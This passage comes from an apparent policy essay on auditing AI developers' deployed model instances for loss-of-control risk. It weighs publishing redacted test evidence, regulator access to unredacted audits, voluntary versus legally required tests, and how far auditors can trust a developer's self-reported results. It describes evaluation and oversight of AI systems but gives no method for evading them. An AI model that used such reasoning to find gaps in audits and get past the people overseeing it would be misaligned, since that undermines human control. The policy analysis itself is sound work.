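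Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes a different remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

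A test of customers' instances only partly suits this proposal. Its central claim, such as that at most 0.1% of listed instances can solve 60 of 200 tasks, is precise enough to verify, but much of the evidence can never be published because the transcripts quote customers' files. The auditor could release the full transcripts from its planted accounts, with dangerous details removed, since those contain nobody's private data. It could also release the harness, and the tasks once it had replaced them with new ones. Readers could then judge the quality of the test themselves, and would have to trust the developer mainly to have run the same test on customers' instances.

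A legislature or regulator with the legal power to obtain an unredacted audit could also check whether the redactions had hidden anything important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the November assessment and would accept the redactions if they were necessary to get it. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. But the prospect of having to hand over unredacted audits might make developers less willing to let outsiders produce them, unless the law required the audits.

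Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without voluntary tests. Weak voluntary tests could do harm if the alternative is a compulsory system with real inspectors, because they could make that system seem unnecessary. If the alternative is no tests at all, even a weak test is useful, because it catches careless errors and gives auditors practice that a later law could draw on. A developer and an auditor could start voluntary tests next month, but even the Illinois audits, which might eventually cover customers' instances, don't begin until 2028, so for now the alternative is closer to no tests.

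The case for starting is stronger if the auditor describes the result accurately. The evidence supports saying "The developer ran our test on 3,000 instances and reported that none crossed the line; we repeated 284 of them", but "independently audited" suggests much more. The auditor can also state the nearest assurance level and what can go undetected at that level, and insist on the right to correct a developer that exaggerates the result in its advertising.

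Whether good faith is enough also depends on how the result is used. A developer looking for mistakes in its own memory system has every reason to run the test properly, so a total based on good faith is adequate. It is a much weaker basis for letting a developer connect its most capable model to millions of customers' private files. The developer could then lose its main product over a bad result, so it would be most tempted to mislead when an error would do the most damage. A regulator making that decision should ask for at least AAL-2 evidence and treat as unknown anything that only a determined deceiver could have hidden.
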